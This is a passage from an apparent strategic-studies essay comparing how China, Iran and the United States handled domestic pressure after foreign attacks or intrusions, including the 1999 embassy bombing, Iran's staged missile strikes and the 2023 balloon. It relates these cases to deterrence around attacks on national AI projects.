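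China's negotiators also weakened the message. Wu quotes an American embassy officer who recalled them repeatedly saying that the Chinese public demanded a tough response, even as the government was forbidding students to demonstrate. By Weiss's reasoning, the Americans were right to pay more attention to the ban, because banning a patriotic march is politically risky, whereas any government can claim that its public is angry.

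It is harder to show that the 1999 protests changed what Washington did. Clinton's public apology on 10 May came after two days of attacks on American missions, as the theory predicts. But Sasser had apologised on the first morning, before the protests reached their height, and Clinton had already written to Jiang. The protests may only have sped up a public apology that Clinton would have made anyway.

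The United States also admitted fault in 1999 and denied it in 2001. Johnson made this point to a Chinese diplomat who compared the two cases. This difference alone could explain why China received a full apology after permitting protest and only a carefully worded letter after stopping it.

### Message, real anger or manipulation

Scholars have explained the 1999 protests in three main ways. Weiss argues that permitting them showed that China would not easily give way. Others emphasise genuine anger that the government had little choice but to let people express. Peter Gries, in *China's New Nationalism* (2004), disagreed with Western reporters who had treated the marchers as the Party's puppets. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who studied students in Beijing that year, also thought their outrage was real, though short-lived, and described conflicts between them and the officials who tried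 to manage them. The third explanation is that the Party stirred up the anger, or at least prolonged it, for its own benefit.

Some evidence suggests that the government manipulated the protests. Officials provided the buses and issued the permits. The Chinese media did not report the American apologies until 11 May, so people marched for three days without knowing about them. Wu suspects that the government delayed the news because it thought the apologies inadequate, but whatever the reason, the delay kept people angry. The protests also faded quickly once the police stopped admitting most groups.

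But the leaders had not planned protests of that size, and they had to pay for some of the damage. The order of events also suggests that they weren't thinking mainly about Washington at first. When they decided on the morning of 8 May to let students march, the American government had barely responded, and the leaders expected the students to march anyway. They combined more marches with suspended talks only on 9 May, after the American replies had disappointed them. The anger seems to have been real, and the government first allowed students to express it and later used it in dealing with Washington.

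The government may have stopped protests in 2001 for reasons other than a wish to reassure Washington. The leaders thought that the collision was an accident. They also remembered nearly losing control two years earlier, which Wu considers an important reason for the tougher policy. The disappearance of one pilot at sea may have angered the public less than the killing of three civilians in an embassy. And because China held an American crew and plane, it didn't need protests to get Washington's attention. The two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

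This is less of a problem for Weiss's theory than it may seem, because foreigners can learn from a government's choice even if it wasn't meant as a message, provided that a government determined to hold out would probably have chosen differently. Wilder's inference would have been reasonable even if the censors had been thinking only about order in Beijing. The evidence for deliberate signalling is therefore weaker than the evidence that protest policy gave foreigners useful information. How reliably outsiders can judge Chinese anger is a separate problem.

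### Why China did not strike back

Wu's account of the leadership meetings in May 1999 mentions protests, demands and suspended talks, but no military option. China had no practical way to hit the bombers, which had flown from Missouri. It could have attacked American ships or bases in Asia, but that would have risked war with a far stronger nuclear power without helping the embassy. In the model of the leader's choice, *K* was very large and *B* was close to zero.

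It is still surprising that China's leaders settled in 1999 while believing that somebody had bombed their embassy on purpose. Washington had forgiven Iraq for the attack on the USS *Stark* after accepting that it was a mistake. China's leaders could settle because they had other ways to satisfy people at home. Citizens had marched, and a special plane had brought the embassy's staff home. American missions in China lowered their flags, the American president apologised, and the United States paid compensation. The leadership also accelerated its weapons programmes, which offered hope that China would be harder to bully next time.

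In 2001, according to Osborn, Zhao Yu asked for permission to retaliate immediately by shooting down the crippled EP-3, and his controllers refused. If so, officers on the ground made the most dangerous decision of the crisis before Jiang could have known much about it.

Once the plane had landed, China had little use for force because it could gain more by trading the crew's release for an apology. Prueher told The Wire China that Beijing's bid for the 2008 Olympics, its pending entry into the World Trade Organization and its trade with the United States also moderated its response. Jiang needed his colleagues' agreement too, which slowed the response and made a sudden gamble less likely.

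American restraint also helped. The White House rejected a proposal to send an aircraft carrier group, told Rumsfeld to keep quiet, and avoided calling the crew hostages, although the chairman of the House International Relations Committee used the word. If the American destroyers had stayed, Jiang would have found it harder to release the crew without seeming to yield to gunboats, which remind Chinese people of the century of humiliation.

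Blair adds that the two governments had time to negotiate because they controlled nearly all the information about the collision. Only military personnel were present, nobody posted pictures of it, and the public knew little beyond what officials had announced.

Osborn thinks the crisis could have gone much worse if he had not pulled out of the dive. If the crew had died, he says, Americans might have believed that China had shot the plane down. Bush would then have faced demands to avenge 24 deaths, with only Zhao Yu's word that the collision had been an accident, and Jiang would have had no crew to send home.

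## Staged strikes and rearmament in place of full retaliation

In 1999 and 2001 China's leaders satisfied the public at home by allowing marches, obtaining apologies and honoring a martyr. A government under more pressure, or with less to bargain over, may need to do something that looks more like revenge. It can stage a retaliatory strike, as Iran did in 2020 and 2025, or tell its people and generals that the country will be too strong to attack next time, as China also did after 1999.

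### Ain al-Asad and Al Udeid

After the United States killed Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran's leaders could hardly avoid responding. In a poll conducted with the University of Maryland a few months earlier, about eight in ten Iranians viewed him favourably, and more than fifty people died in a crush at his burial in Kerman. On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Eleven hit the Ain al-Asad base.

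Iran told the Iraqi prime minister about an hour beforehand that an attack was coming, but did not name the bases. American intelligence had already noticed the preparations, and commanders had flown out many people and aircraft and sent other personnel to shelters. Nobody died, but Iranian state television reported 80 dead Americans, while the foreign minister said Iran had "concluded" a proportionate response. President Trump wrote that all was well and did not strike back.

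The attack was more dangerous than this suggests. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later said he might have lost 100 to 150 people if he had not evacuated the base. The blasts still gave about 110 people brain injuries, which the Pentagon disclosed only gradually. The crisis had begun with the death of one American contractor, so even a few deaths at Ain al-Asad could have restarted it.

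On 22 June 2025 American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump announced it on television within hours. This is the closest case to an open attack on a rival's prestige technology programme. Iran's government had long presented uranium enrichment as a national right and a scientific triumph, and celebrated an annual Nuclear Technology Day.

Iran retaliated the next day by firing missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*, Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had fired 14, one for each bomb the Americans had dropped. A matching number is easy to explain to a television audience, although each American bomb weighed about 30,000 pounds and was built to destroy buried bunkers. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran also said it had chosen the base because it was outside populated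 areas.

Iran gave much better warning this time, sending notice through Qatar, which closed its airspace. The base was already nearly empty. The Americans had brought in extra Patriot air defence systems from Japan and Korea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*. One missile got through and destroyed a dome housing a $15 million communications terminal. Satellite images showed the rest of the base largely untouched, according to Marine Corps Times' *Iran hit dome on US air base in Qatar in June attack* (2025).

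Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls its missiles, called the attack "devastating and powerful". Qadi (2025) noted in *Iran's Missile Strike on U.S. Base in Qatar Damaged Strategic Communications Facility* that Tehran claimed victory and Washington called the response weak. Trump thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel the same day. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged in its *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* that Iranian leaders had designed the strike to restore deterrence without further escalation. Mohammed el-Nawawy, an academic quoted by Doha News, thought the warning was also meant to protect Iran's friendship with Qatar.

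Iran's limited retaliation against the United States offers little encouragement to anyone planning to sabotage a Chinese or American AI project. Iran had lost prized facilities in full view of its people, and its response damaged a dome. But it was already ten days into a war with Israel, which had killed many of its senior commanders and wrecked much of its air defence. It staged retaliation only against the United States, the enemy it was least able to fight. Its attacks on Israel were not staged, and its missiles killed more than two dozen people there during the war. Losing a data centre would not leave China or the United States as weak as Iran was.

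In a quieter response, Iran's parliament voted within days to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the president signed the law in early July. The Americans could replace a communications terminal easily enough, but losing sight of whatever remained of the nuclear programme was a more serious setback to the purpose of the bombing.

### Whether anyone at home was satisfied

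The evidence on Iranian opinion is thin. No large crowds demanded a second strike after Ain al-Asad, which suggests that the first helped satisfy public demand for retaliation, but another event soon drew attention away. A few hours after the missiles landed, an Iranian air defence crew expecting an American counter-attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The government denied responsibility for three days. When it admitted the truth, protesters in several cities called their leaders liars.

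The shooting down of the airliner makes it impossible to tell how much the missile strikes had calmed the public. It also shows that a staged strike carries a risk however the enemy responds. A government can't be certain that its opponent will recognise the strike as limited, so it has to put its forces on alert, and frightened crews make mistakes.

Not all Iranians were asking for revenge, either. After the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in an attack in 2026, state media mourned him but people in many cities celebrated, according to The Daily Star's *Khamenei's killing and Iran's war on the Arab states, explained* (2026). Those people are unlikely to have wanted him to retaliate for the attack on a uranium plant the year before. The staged strike of 2025 was probably aimed at a narrower domestic audience of loyal government supporters and the IRGC.

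Supporters who trust state television may well accept an inflated account of the damage. IRGC commanders are harder to fool because they know about the warning and can see satellite images. In the model of the leader's choice, the share of anger that staging removes, *s*, may therefore be lowest among the people best placed to punish the leader. The commanders might still accept a staged strike if they fear a bigger war as much as he does.

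### The limit: February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. New Lines Magazine's *Iran Strikes Back at the Gulf* (2026) noted that the operation was far larger than the June 2025 strikes and that Trump presented it as an attempt at regime change. The first strikes killed Khamenei and at least forty other senior figures, according to Quillette's *The End of Strategic Ambiguity* (2026).

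Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including Qatar, whose friendship it had been careful to protect eight months earlier. The NUS Middle East Institute's *Strategic Calculations Behind US-Israeli Strikes on Iran* records that some of the targets were civilian. They included Dubai's international airport, and the attacks also damaged Amazon data centres. Within days, strikes had spread to at least 11 countries, according to ABC News' *Iran will 'spread the pain' with more attacks* (2026).

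The most important change was probably what Iran's rulers stood to lose. A staged strike makes sense if the attacker is likely to stop afterwards. In 2025 Trump had bombed three sites and wanted to stop there. In 2026 he was calling for the government's removal, and according to ORF Middle East, Tehran saw the war as a fight for survival. Restraint could no longer keep the government safe, so the fear of provoking something worse was a much weaker reason to hold back.

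Iran also had a strategic reason to hit its neighbours. *Hoping to pressure end to war, Iran aims fire at Arab neighbors* (Berman, 2026) describes Iran's bet that the Gulf states, which depend on stability, would press Trump to call off the war. In the first days the bet was failing because the attacks made those states defiant. Quillette adds that Iran had learned in 2025 that Israel would intercept most of what it fired, which made Israel a less rewarding target.

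Khamenei's death may also have made it harder to stage a strike. Staging takes considerable control, since someone has to choose a harmless target, send the warning and make sure no other unit fires. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026) said it was unclear who was ruling Iran on the evening of the attack. The Daily Star said Khamenei was probably dead before the first missiles reached the Gulf, and that those early attacks looked uncalculated.

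But confusion can't fully explain the response. Iranian officials had promised before the war to retaliate against Israel and American bases across the region, so part of the response was planned while Khamenei was alive. The pressure on neighbours also continued after the first shock. On 9 May, according to the Hoover Institution, media linked to the IRGC demanded that foreign operators of undersea cables obtain Iranian permits and pay tolls.

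Iran's earlier restraint may also have contributed. The strike on Al Udeid was supposed to restore deterrence, but Washington publicly called it weak, and American bombers came back within a year. An Iranian commander could easily conclude that a harmless reply had invited the next attack. There is little direct evidence that Iran's leaders reasoned this way, and a harsher reply in 2025 might have brought the larger war sooner. But any staged strike has this problem, because clearly showing the attacker that it was meant to do no harm gives him less reason to fear attacking again.

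### What China's leaders decided in 1999

Rearmament avoids some of these dangers because it does not involve firing missiles, at least immediately. It was part of China's response from the start. On 8 May 1999, hours after bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin told the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, that China must strengthen its economy and defences faster. He said that China would probably have been attacked already without the nuclear weapons and satellites developed under Mao.

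He was careful to limit the commitment. The next day he reminded his colleagues how far China lagged behind the United States and urged them to stay calm and gain time. On 11 May he repeated Deng Xiaoping's rule that economic development came first unless there was a large-scale invasion. Pang Zhongying, a Chinese scholar quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China sends 'message to Nato' with Xi's visit to Belgrade embassy bombing* (2024), explains that a worse quarrel with Washington could have endangered China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the domestic reforms tied to it.

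*The PLA and the Kosovo Conflict* (Dreyer, 2000) describes generals who used the prospect of a Western attack on China to demand a bigger budget. Li Desheng, a retired general of 83, said China must have whatever new weapons other countries had, and some they didn't. Students at Beijing's two leading universities reportedly called for aircraft carriers, and an online campaign was said to have raised 11 million yuan towards one. Other officers thought an arms race was a trap like the one that had helped ruin the Soviet economy, and preferred to train soldiers to use the equipment they already had.

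Jiang said China knew the wolf would attack but had to "dance with the wolf" anyway. Dreyer concludes that the leadership gave each school of military thought some money for its preferred approach. This funding was a cheap way to keep the generals loyal, and it let Jiang tell hardliners he was preparing for the next confrontation while settling the current one.

The most direct product of the bombing was a secret weapons programme. Cheung (2023), in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, told a commission of the US Congress that China set up the 995 Project Leading Small Group in response to the attack. The number stands for May 1999. The group oversees the development of major weapons, especially for strategic deterrence, and Cheung lists it first among the organisations that shape China's future arsenal. It was still working to five-year plans in 2023.

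Its weapons and spending are mostly secret, so it is unclear which of China's missiles or aircraft came from it. Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, describes the broader priorities in the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* (2024). The satellite-guided bombs had hit the embassy from different angles and gone through several floors, one reaching the basement. The army decided it had to master such weapons and rebuild its air defences with early-warning satellites, radar that could detect stealth aircraft, and better interceptor missiles.

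### What the budgets show

If the bombing set off a general build-up, defence spending should have accelerated soon afterwards. China normally announces its defence budget in March, so the 1999 figure came too early to reflect the bombing. The totals below come from the Congressional China Caucus' *China's Defense Spending*, and the announced increases from the Heritage Foundation's *Questioning the CIA's Claim of a Drop in China's Military Spending*. The two columns don't match exactly, probably because China compares each new budget with what it actually spent the year before.

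| Year | Defence budget (billion yuan) | Announced increase | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 80.57 | 12.7% | |
| 1998 | 90.99 | 12.8% | |
| 1999 | 104.65 | 12.7% | Before the bombing |
| 2000 | 120.75 | 12.7% | First budget after the bombing |
| 2001 | 144.2 | 18% | Before the Hainan collision |
| 2002 | 169.44 | 17.7% | First budget after the collision |
| 2003 | 185.3 | 9.6% | |

China's first defense budget after the bombing rose by the same percentage as the one before it, and China had announced a double-digit increase every year since 1989. Brookings' *China's Hollow Military* explains that much of the 1999 increase compensated the army for giving up its businesses, so that money did not pay for new capability.

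The jump came in 2001. It could be a delayed effect of the 1999 bombing, because China's defence planners work to the same five-year cycle as its civilian planners. A new plan began in 2001, which would have been their first good opportunity to fund changes based on the lessons of 1999. But a British minister told Parliament that the official reasons were better pay and the need for high technology (Hansard, 2001), and only the second is closely related to guided bombs.

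The change is clearer over a longer period. Yue says that military spending hit a low of 1.03% of national output in 1997 and had reached 1.38% by 2007, according to official figures. Between 1988 and 1997, the budget grew by an average of 14.5% a year while the economy, measured in current prices, grew by 20.7%. Over the next ten years, the figures were 15.9% and 12.5%. The military's share of the economy therefore started to rise mainly because economic growth slowed while the budget kept growing at about its old pace, and the rise began slightly before the bombing.

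None of this rules out a large effect on weapons research, because China's published defence budget leaves out most of that research. Cheung explains that the money goes through other parts of the state budget, including special programmes such as 995. He estimates that the security agencies' undisclosed science spending in 2011 was about 110 billion yuan, or 18% of the official defence budget. A foreign analyst relying on the published figures could have missed the most important consequence of the bombing.

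### How much the bombing caused

China was already preparing for high-technology war. In June 1991 its military academy held a forum on the lessons of the Gulf War, in which American precision weapons had defeated an army equipped much like China's own. Jiang approved a new strategy in 1993. During the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups nearby, and China could not stop them. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"* traces China's plans for its own carriers and for missiles that could sink American ones to that crisis.

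One Chinese military idea followed a similar sequence. In *Demystifying Shashoujian*, Bruzdzinski studied the term *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace", a surprise weapon that lets a weaker side beat a stronger one. The term became noticeable in Chinese defence writing in 1995 and increasingly prominent by 1999, and there were signs of a formal secret programme in 2000. The idea predates the bombing, but the bombing may have helped turn it into an organised programme.

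The Kosovo air campaign's effect on China's rearmament is harder to separate from that of the embassy bombing, which happened during the campaign. Dreyer notes that General Xiong Guangkai gathered about 100 officers and experts in mid-April, some three weeks before the bombing, to discuss how China should protect itself. A war fought without United Nations approval over a government's treatment of its own people had obvious implications for Tibet and Taiwan. China would therefore have had strong reasons to rearm even if the embassy had not been hit.

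In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, gave the Chinese army another argument for higher spending when he described ties with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. Chinese media blamed Washington, and generals reportedly debated military action. Any decision to spend more that autumn could have owed as much to Lee's statement as to the embassy bombing. *Circumstances Affecting China's Defense Budget Increase* (Xia, 2000), written by an economist at a Chinese military institute, listed six influences on the budget, all of which pointed towards spending more. Sudden changes in national security were only one of them.

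On this evidence, the bombing mainly affected the speed and priority of China's rearmament. The Gulf War and Kosovo had shown Chinese officers which weapons to want, and Taiwan was a likely place to use them. The bombing made it politically difficult to tell the officers to wait, and it led to a new body near the top of the system that could push projects through. Yue says the bombing accelerated reforms that a lack of money had slowed. But he and the other experts were speaking for its 25th anniversary, when it was natural to give the bombing plenty of credit.

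The 2001 collision seems to have had little effect on military spending. The 17.7% budget increase sometimes linked to it was announced on 6 March, nearly four weeks before the collision. The next budget grew at about the same rate, and in 2003 growth fell below 10%. According to the Hoover Institution, the finance minister spoke of high technology in 2002, while army delegates insisted that most of the new money was for pay. No program like Project 995 is known to have followed the collision. It may have strengthened the case for keeping American aircraft away from the coast, but officers already wanted to do that.

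### A response the attacker may not notice

This kind of build-up is not retaliation as defined here. It did not harm the United States at the time, and much of it was secret, so China cannot have meant Americans to understand it as a response to the bombing. The weapons would also deter attackers who had nothing to do with Belgrade. To retaliate in the strict sense, China would have to use the weapons, or threaten to use them, in response to the embassy bombing.

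At home, however, rearmament serves some of the same purposes. It lets a leader tell angry citizens that the insult has consequences and gives commanders a reason to accept restraint. But the leader has to keep the grievance alive to justify the effort. In 2024 Xi Jinping wrote in a Serbian newspaper that China should never forget the bombing. Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist quoted by the South China Morning Post, thinks a similar attack today would cause a major crisis.

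An attacker could easily miss all this. The National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999) records a meeting of thirteen American specialists on 30 June 1999 to discuss China's intentions. Some expected China to increase defence spending markedly and buy more weapons from Russia. Others thought it would stay focused on economic growth and avoid confrontation. Both groups were partly right. By December, China and the United States had agreed on trade and compensation, and a leading Party journal was writing that international tension had begun to ease.

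Calm after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the victim has accepted it. It is also weak evidence of a secret build-up, since Assad kept quiet about his reactor and never managed to rebuild it. China differed in having a fast-growing economy and officers who already knew what they wanted to buy.

This matters for MAIM because the United States and China both have the money and engineers to follow China's example. Either could absorb the loss of a data centre, negotiate, and rebuild underground with better air defences and fewer foreign visitors. The attacker would gain some time but then face a project that was harder to watch and hit, run by people who expected another attack.

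## Opposition politicians and the press: the 2023 balloon

After the clash at Galwan, China's government did not disclose its own soldiers' deaths for eight months. An American president can rarely hide bad news that long, because reporters publish what they find and the other party gains by asking why he hasn't acted. Usually the press publicizes an incident, rivals then call the leader weak, and the leader acts partly to counter that charge.

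How loudly rivals complain depends on what they expect the leader to do. A politician who helps talk a president into a war may have to answer for it. Hillary Clinton voted as an opposition senator in 2002 to authorise force against Iraq, and the vote hurt her 2008 presidential campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic gains 1 by calling the president weak but loses 5 if his demand persuades the president to take an action that goes wrong. If the demand has a 60% chance of changing the decision, and the action has a 50% chance of going wrong, the expected loss is 1.5 and the critic does better to keep quiet. If he is sure the president will act anyway, he can criticise without that risk, and can say afterwards that the president acted too late. Loud demands for force are therefore poor evidence of how much risk the opposition would accept if it had to decide.

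The Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 drew a reaction from opposition politicians and the press within a week. It was an intrusion rather than an attack, so it provides only limited evidence about how governments decide whether to retaliate after an attack.

### From Alaska to Montana

On Saturday 28 January the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, tracked the balloon as it approached Alaska. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, let it pass. In a briefing published by Erickson (2023) as *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, he said that the balloon posed no physical military threat and that he could not take immediate action because it showed no "hostile act or hostile intent".

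The balloon drifted over Canada and re-entered the United States on Tuesday 31 January. That day General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told President Biden about it, and Biden asked for options, according to CNN (2023). By Wednesday the balloon was over Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base houses many of America's nuclear missiles. Biden wanted to shoot it down, but Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin advised him to wait until it was over water.

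Pentagon officials later explained the wait at a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing, *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023). The balloon was 200 feet tall and carried a load the size of a jetliner. They rated the danger to people below as moderate to significant if it were shot down, and the danger of Chinese intelligence collection as only low to moderate, since the military knew where the balloon was and could protect sensitive sites. Waiting also gave them time to study the balloon and a better chance of recovering its equipment.

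The White House had not told the public about the balloon. The Business Standard's *From China to big sky*, a syndicated Bloomberg article citing anonymous officials, reports that the administration wanted to keep it quiet because Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing. Fox News later reported on State Department records of talks with Chinese diplomats that Wednesday, in which Blinken said that publicity could have "profound implications for our relationship" and another official warned that the longer the problem lasted, the more likely the news was to get out. The Fox report relies on two Trump administration officials, who had an interest in embarrassing their predecessors. Blinken's spokesperson replied that Blinken had argued strongly for telling the public. Both accounts could be true, since he may have warned Beijing about publicity while favouring it himself.

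A local newspaper eventually forced officials to address the balloon publicly. On Wednesday the authorities stopped flights around Billings, Montana, for several hours, and people began looking up. Chase Doak, a former *Billings Gazette* photographer, saw what looked like a tiny moon and called Larry Mayer, the paper's photo editor. Mayer sent pictures and questions to the aviation regulator, the governor's office and NORAD, according to News From The States' *Billings photojournalists recall seeing balloon before it was identified, shot down*.

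The *Gazette* published a photograph on the afternoon of Thursday, 2 February. Just before 4:30 p.m., the Pentagon told reporters to expect a briefing on a "national security issue" within the hour (Washington Examiner, *China expresses surprise as 'spy balloon' floating over Montana casts shadow*, 2023). One official told CNN that one reason for going public was "that people were just going to see the damn thing".

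### The cancelled visit and the shoot-down

Republicans attacked Biden at once. Donald Trump posted "shoot down the balloon", and others, including former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, called the delay a sign of weakness. Biden ignored reporters' questions throughout Friday.

Blinken postponed his trip that day, hours before he was due to leave. A State Department official told CNN that the balloon would have narrowed what Blinken could discuss in Beijing. Bloomberg's sources expected little from the talks and said the people making the decision thought the trip was not worth the "potential domestic political costs". They particularly feared that the balloon might crash and hurt someone while Blinken was in China.

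On Friday night Biden approved a plan to destroy the balloon over the sea. The next day, 4 February, the aviation regulator closed airspace about twice the size of Massachusetts, and at 2:39 p.m. an American fighter shot the balloon down with one missile, six miles off South Carolina. Biden told reporters that he had ordered the shoot-down on Wednesday (Baldor, 2023, *US downs Chinese balloon, a flashpoint in US-China tensions*). In his State of the Union address three days later, he cited the shoot-down as proof that he would act when China threatened American sovereignty.

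### Critics change the charge

After Biden had the balloon shot down, his critics complained that he had acted too late. At the Senate hearing on 9 February, the Republican Susan Collins said it "defies belief" that the military had found no earlier safe opportunity, and argued that the delay had weakened deterrence. The Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski was furious that the balloon had crossed her state without being shot down, according to Alaska Public Media's *Sen. Lisa Murkowski takes Biden administration to task over Chinese spy balloon* (2023).

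Democrats were not much gentler. Jon Tester, the Montana Democrat who chaired the hearing, began by rebuking colleagues for scoring "cheap political points". He then told the Pentagon's witnesses that he didn't want "a damn balloon" crossing the country if they could have shot it down over the Aleutian Islands. Tester faced re-election the following year in a state that Trump had won easily, so he had reason to avoid sounding like the president's defender.

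After a classified briefing the same day, Tester said he was satisfied and had heard "more concrete answers", according to *DoD Struggles to Answer Questions on Chinese Balloon in Congressional Testimony* (2023). This fits Carson's suggestion that presidents can reassure members of Congress in private, though Tester belonged to the president's party and had less to gain by staying angry.

Also on 9 February, the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to condemn the Chinese Communist Party for a "brazen violation" of American sovereignty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) called the vote a rare and swift bipartisan rebuke of Beijing. But the resolution condemned China, not Biden's handling of the balloon, so members could support it without backing him. Rep. John Rose, a Republican who voted for it, accused Biden of "utmost weakness" in a statement the same day (Office of Rep. John Rose, *U.S.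 Rep. Rose Votes to Condemn the Chinese Communist Party*, 2023).

The public didn't rally behind Biden either, but it didn't turn against him. Gallup put his job approval at 41% in its poll of 2–22 January and 42% in its poll of 1–23 February. The February poll also found that 15% of Americans had a very or mostly favourable opinion of China, down from 20% a year earlier. These are blunt measures of the balloon's effect, because the February interviews began before the Pentagon's announcement and neither question mentioned the balloon. Still, a week of being called weak on television seems to have hurt Biden very little.

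### Three more objects

American fighters then shot down three more objects: one off northern Alaska on 10 February, one over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and one over Lake Huron on 12 February. The balloon was the first aircraft the United States had shot down over its own territory since the Second World War.

According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), NORAD had been watching the airspace more closely since the balloon and had enhanced its radar, which may partly explain why it was finding more objects. Officials said the objects were shot down with missiles because they flew much lower than the balloon and might have endangered airliners.

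Biden got some credit for speed. Sen. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, thanked the administration for "learning from its prior inaction" (Office of Sen. Roger Wicker, *Wicker Statement on Latest U.S. Airspace Incursion*, 2023). But a leader who acts fast to escape a charge of weakness can also give critics evidence for it. Sen. Susan Collins said that the quick shoot-downs raised very serious questions about the slow one (Office of Sen. Susan Collins, *Tester, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Resolution Condemning Chinese Spy Balloon*).

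On 14 February, officials said the three objects probably had nothing to do with China and belonged to private owners. The missiles used to shoot them down had cost at least $1.5 million. On 16 February, Biden ordered a review to produce "sharper rules" for unknown objects, as Megerian (2023) reported in *Biden wants ‘sharper rules’ on unknown aerial objects*. Documents released in 2024 traced debris from the Lake Huron object to a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment.

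### What politics changed

The press was the main reason the announcement came when it did. Without the photographs, the White House would probably have stayed silent on Thursday, and perhaps until Blinken was home.

Blinken's colleagues said that politics also helped to delay his visit to Beijing. He did not go until June, so the two governments lost more than four months of high-level diplomacy they had spent the winter arranging. There was also a real diplomatic reason to postpone, because the balloon would have dominated the talks, but it would not have done so in the same way if nobody had heard of it.

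Biden's aides insist that he would have shot the balloon down in any case. The best evidence for this is from Wednesday, before the public knew about the balloon. The military was already disrupting flights over Billings as it worked on a response, and CNN reports that many in the administration thought the balloon would have to come down. Publicity can't have brought the shoot-down forward by much, because Saturday was the first chance to do it over the Atlantic.

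But in the Bloomberg article, written while the balloon was still in the air, Biden argued for shooting it down, was overruled, and decided to let it continue while diplomats sought answers from China. That sounds less settled than the standing order he described on Saturday. It is also hard to see how officials could have hoped to keep the balloon secret while planning to destroy it within sight of a beach, after closing three commercial airports. If the photographs had never appeared, Biden might have let it drift out to sea. Gregory Falco, an aerospace security expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought political pressure had prompted a show of force once people had seen the balloon, even though lowering it slowly might have preserved more of the equipment.

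Earlier Chinese balloons do not settle the question. At least four had crossed the United States in recent years without publicity, and nobody shot them down, according to OPB's *This wasn’t the first Chinese balloon over the US* (2023). But those visits were brief, and VanHerck said that NORAD had not detected the balloons at the time, so the military could hardly have chosen restraint. Intelligence agencies identified them later.

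Politics probably made the most difference to the three later shoot-downs. Two weeks earlier, NORAD had let a far larger object cross Alaska because it showed no hostile intent, and no hostile intent was evident in these either. The danger to airliners is a fair reason for treating them differently. But a president who had not just spent a week defending his decision to wait probably would not have fired at three unidentified objects in three days.

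### Whether waiting did any harm

The most serious charge against Biden was that his delay had let China spy on nuclear bases. On 9 February he said the balloon was "not a major breach". In April unnamed officials told NBC News that it had gathered intelligence from several military sites. Straight Arrow News' *Officials* repeated the claim. The Pentagon did not confirm it, and on 29 June said that the balloon had neither collected nor transmitted data over the United States (Perez, 2023, *DoD*). Milley said the same in September, with a high degree of certainty.

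The Pentagon has an obvious interest in concluding that the wait was harmless, but it had the wreckage to examine. It also said that its own precautions had helped, so critics had reason to worry in February. Few people were still paying attention by the time anyone could show that waiting had done no harm, so a leader who holds back may well be proved right too late for it to help him.

### An easy case for action

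The balloon caused no deaths or damage. The historian John Delury, interviewed in ChinaFile's *Straying off Course* (2023), contrasted it with the collision near Hainan in 2001, when a pilot's death made the crisis much more charged.

Biden could also satisfy his critics by shooting down the balloon itself, which had no crew and was over American waters. This was closer to removing an intruder than to retaliating. In the model of the leader's choice, the expected cost of acting, *K*, was close to zero, so even mild criticism was enough to make action attractive. After a bombing or sabotage, there may be nothing to shoot down. A president facing the same accusations would then need a target in the attacker's country or among its forces, and his critics would have to consider that their demands might start a war. The balloon is good evidence of how quickly a charge of weakness forms and how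 readily a president will act to answer it when the risk is low, but weak evidence that the same charge would push him into a dangerous response.

### China plays it down

The Chinese government had a domestic audience too, and the United States had just destroyed Chinese property on live television. On 3 February, before the shoot-down, Beijing had expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. Afterwards it lodged a formal complaint, accused Washington of using force indiscriminately, and reserved the right to respond further. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, but Beijing did not retaliate with force.

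China's cover story, that this was a stray weather balloon, probably made restraint easier. Losing a weather balloon is not very humiliating, but the Chinese public might have expected a stronger response if the government had admitted to losing a military aircraft. Assad's denial that he had a reactor also made restraint easier for him in 2007.

Chinese officials also encouraged people to see the American reaction as absurd. On 14 February a foreign ministry spokeswoman suggested that Washington cared more about a "wandering civilian balloon" than about a train derailment in Ohio. On 12 February maritime authorities in Shandong province announced that China was preparing to shoot down an unidentified object near a naval base. The announcement became a top trending topic on Chinese social media, but state media offered no update the next day. On 13 February the foreign ministry said that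 American balloons had illegally entered Chinese airspace more than ten times since the start of 2022, which the White House denied. Chinese readers now had a version of events in which both countries had a problem with balloons but only the Americans had overreacted.

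## Hardliners inside the state: Russia after the Kerch Bridge and bomber attacks

The loudest domestic critics of Vladimir Putin after an attack on Russia mostly want him to stay in power and fight harder, whereas Biden's critics wanted to beat him or his party at the next election. Putin's critics can't vote him out, and he controls appointments and the security services, but he also needs many of these critics to run his war in Ukraine.

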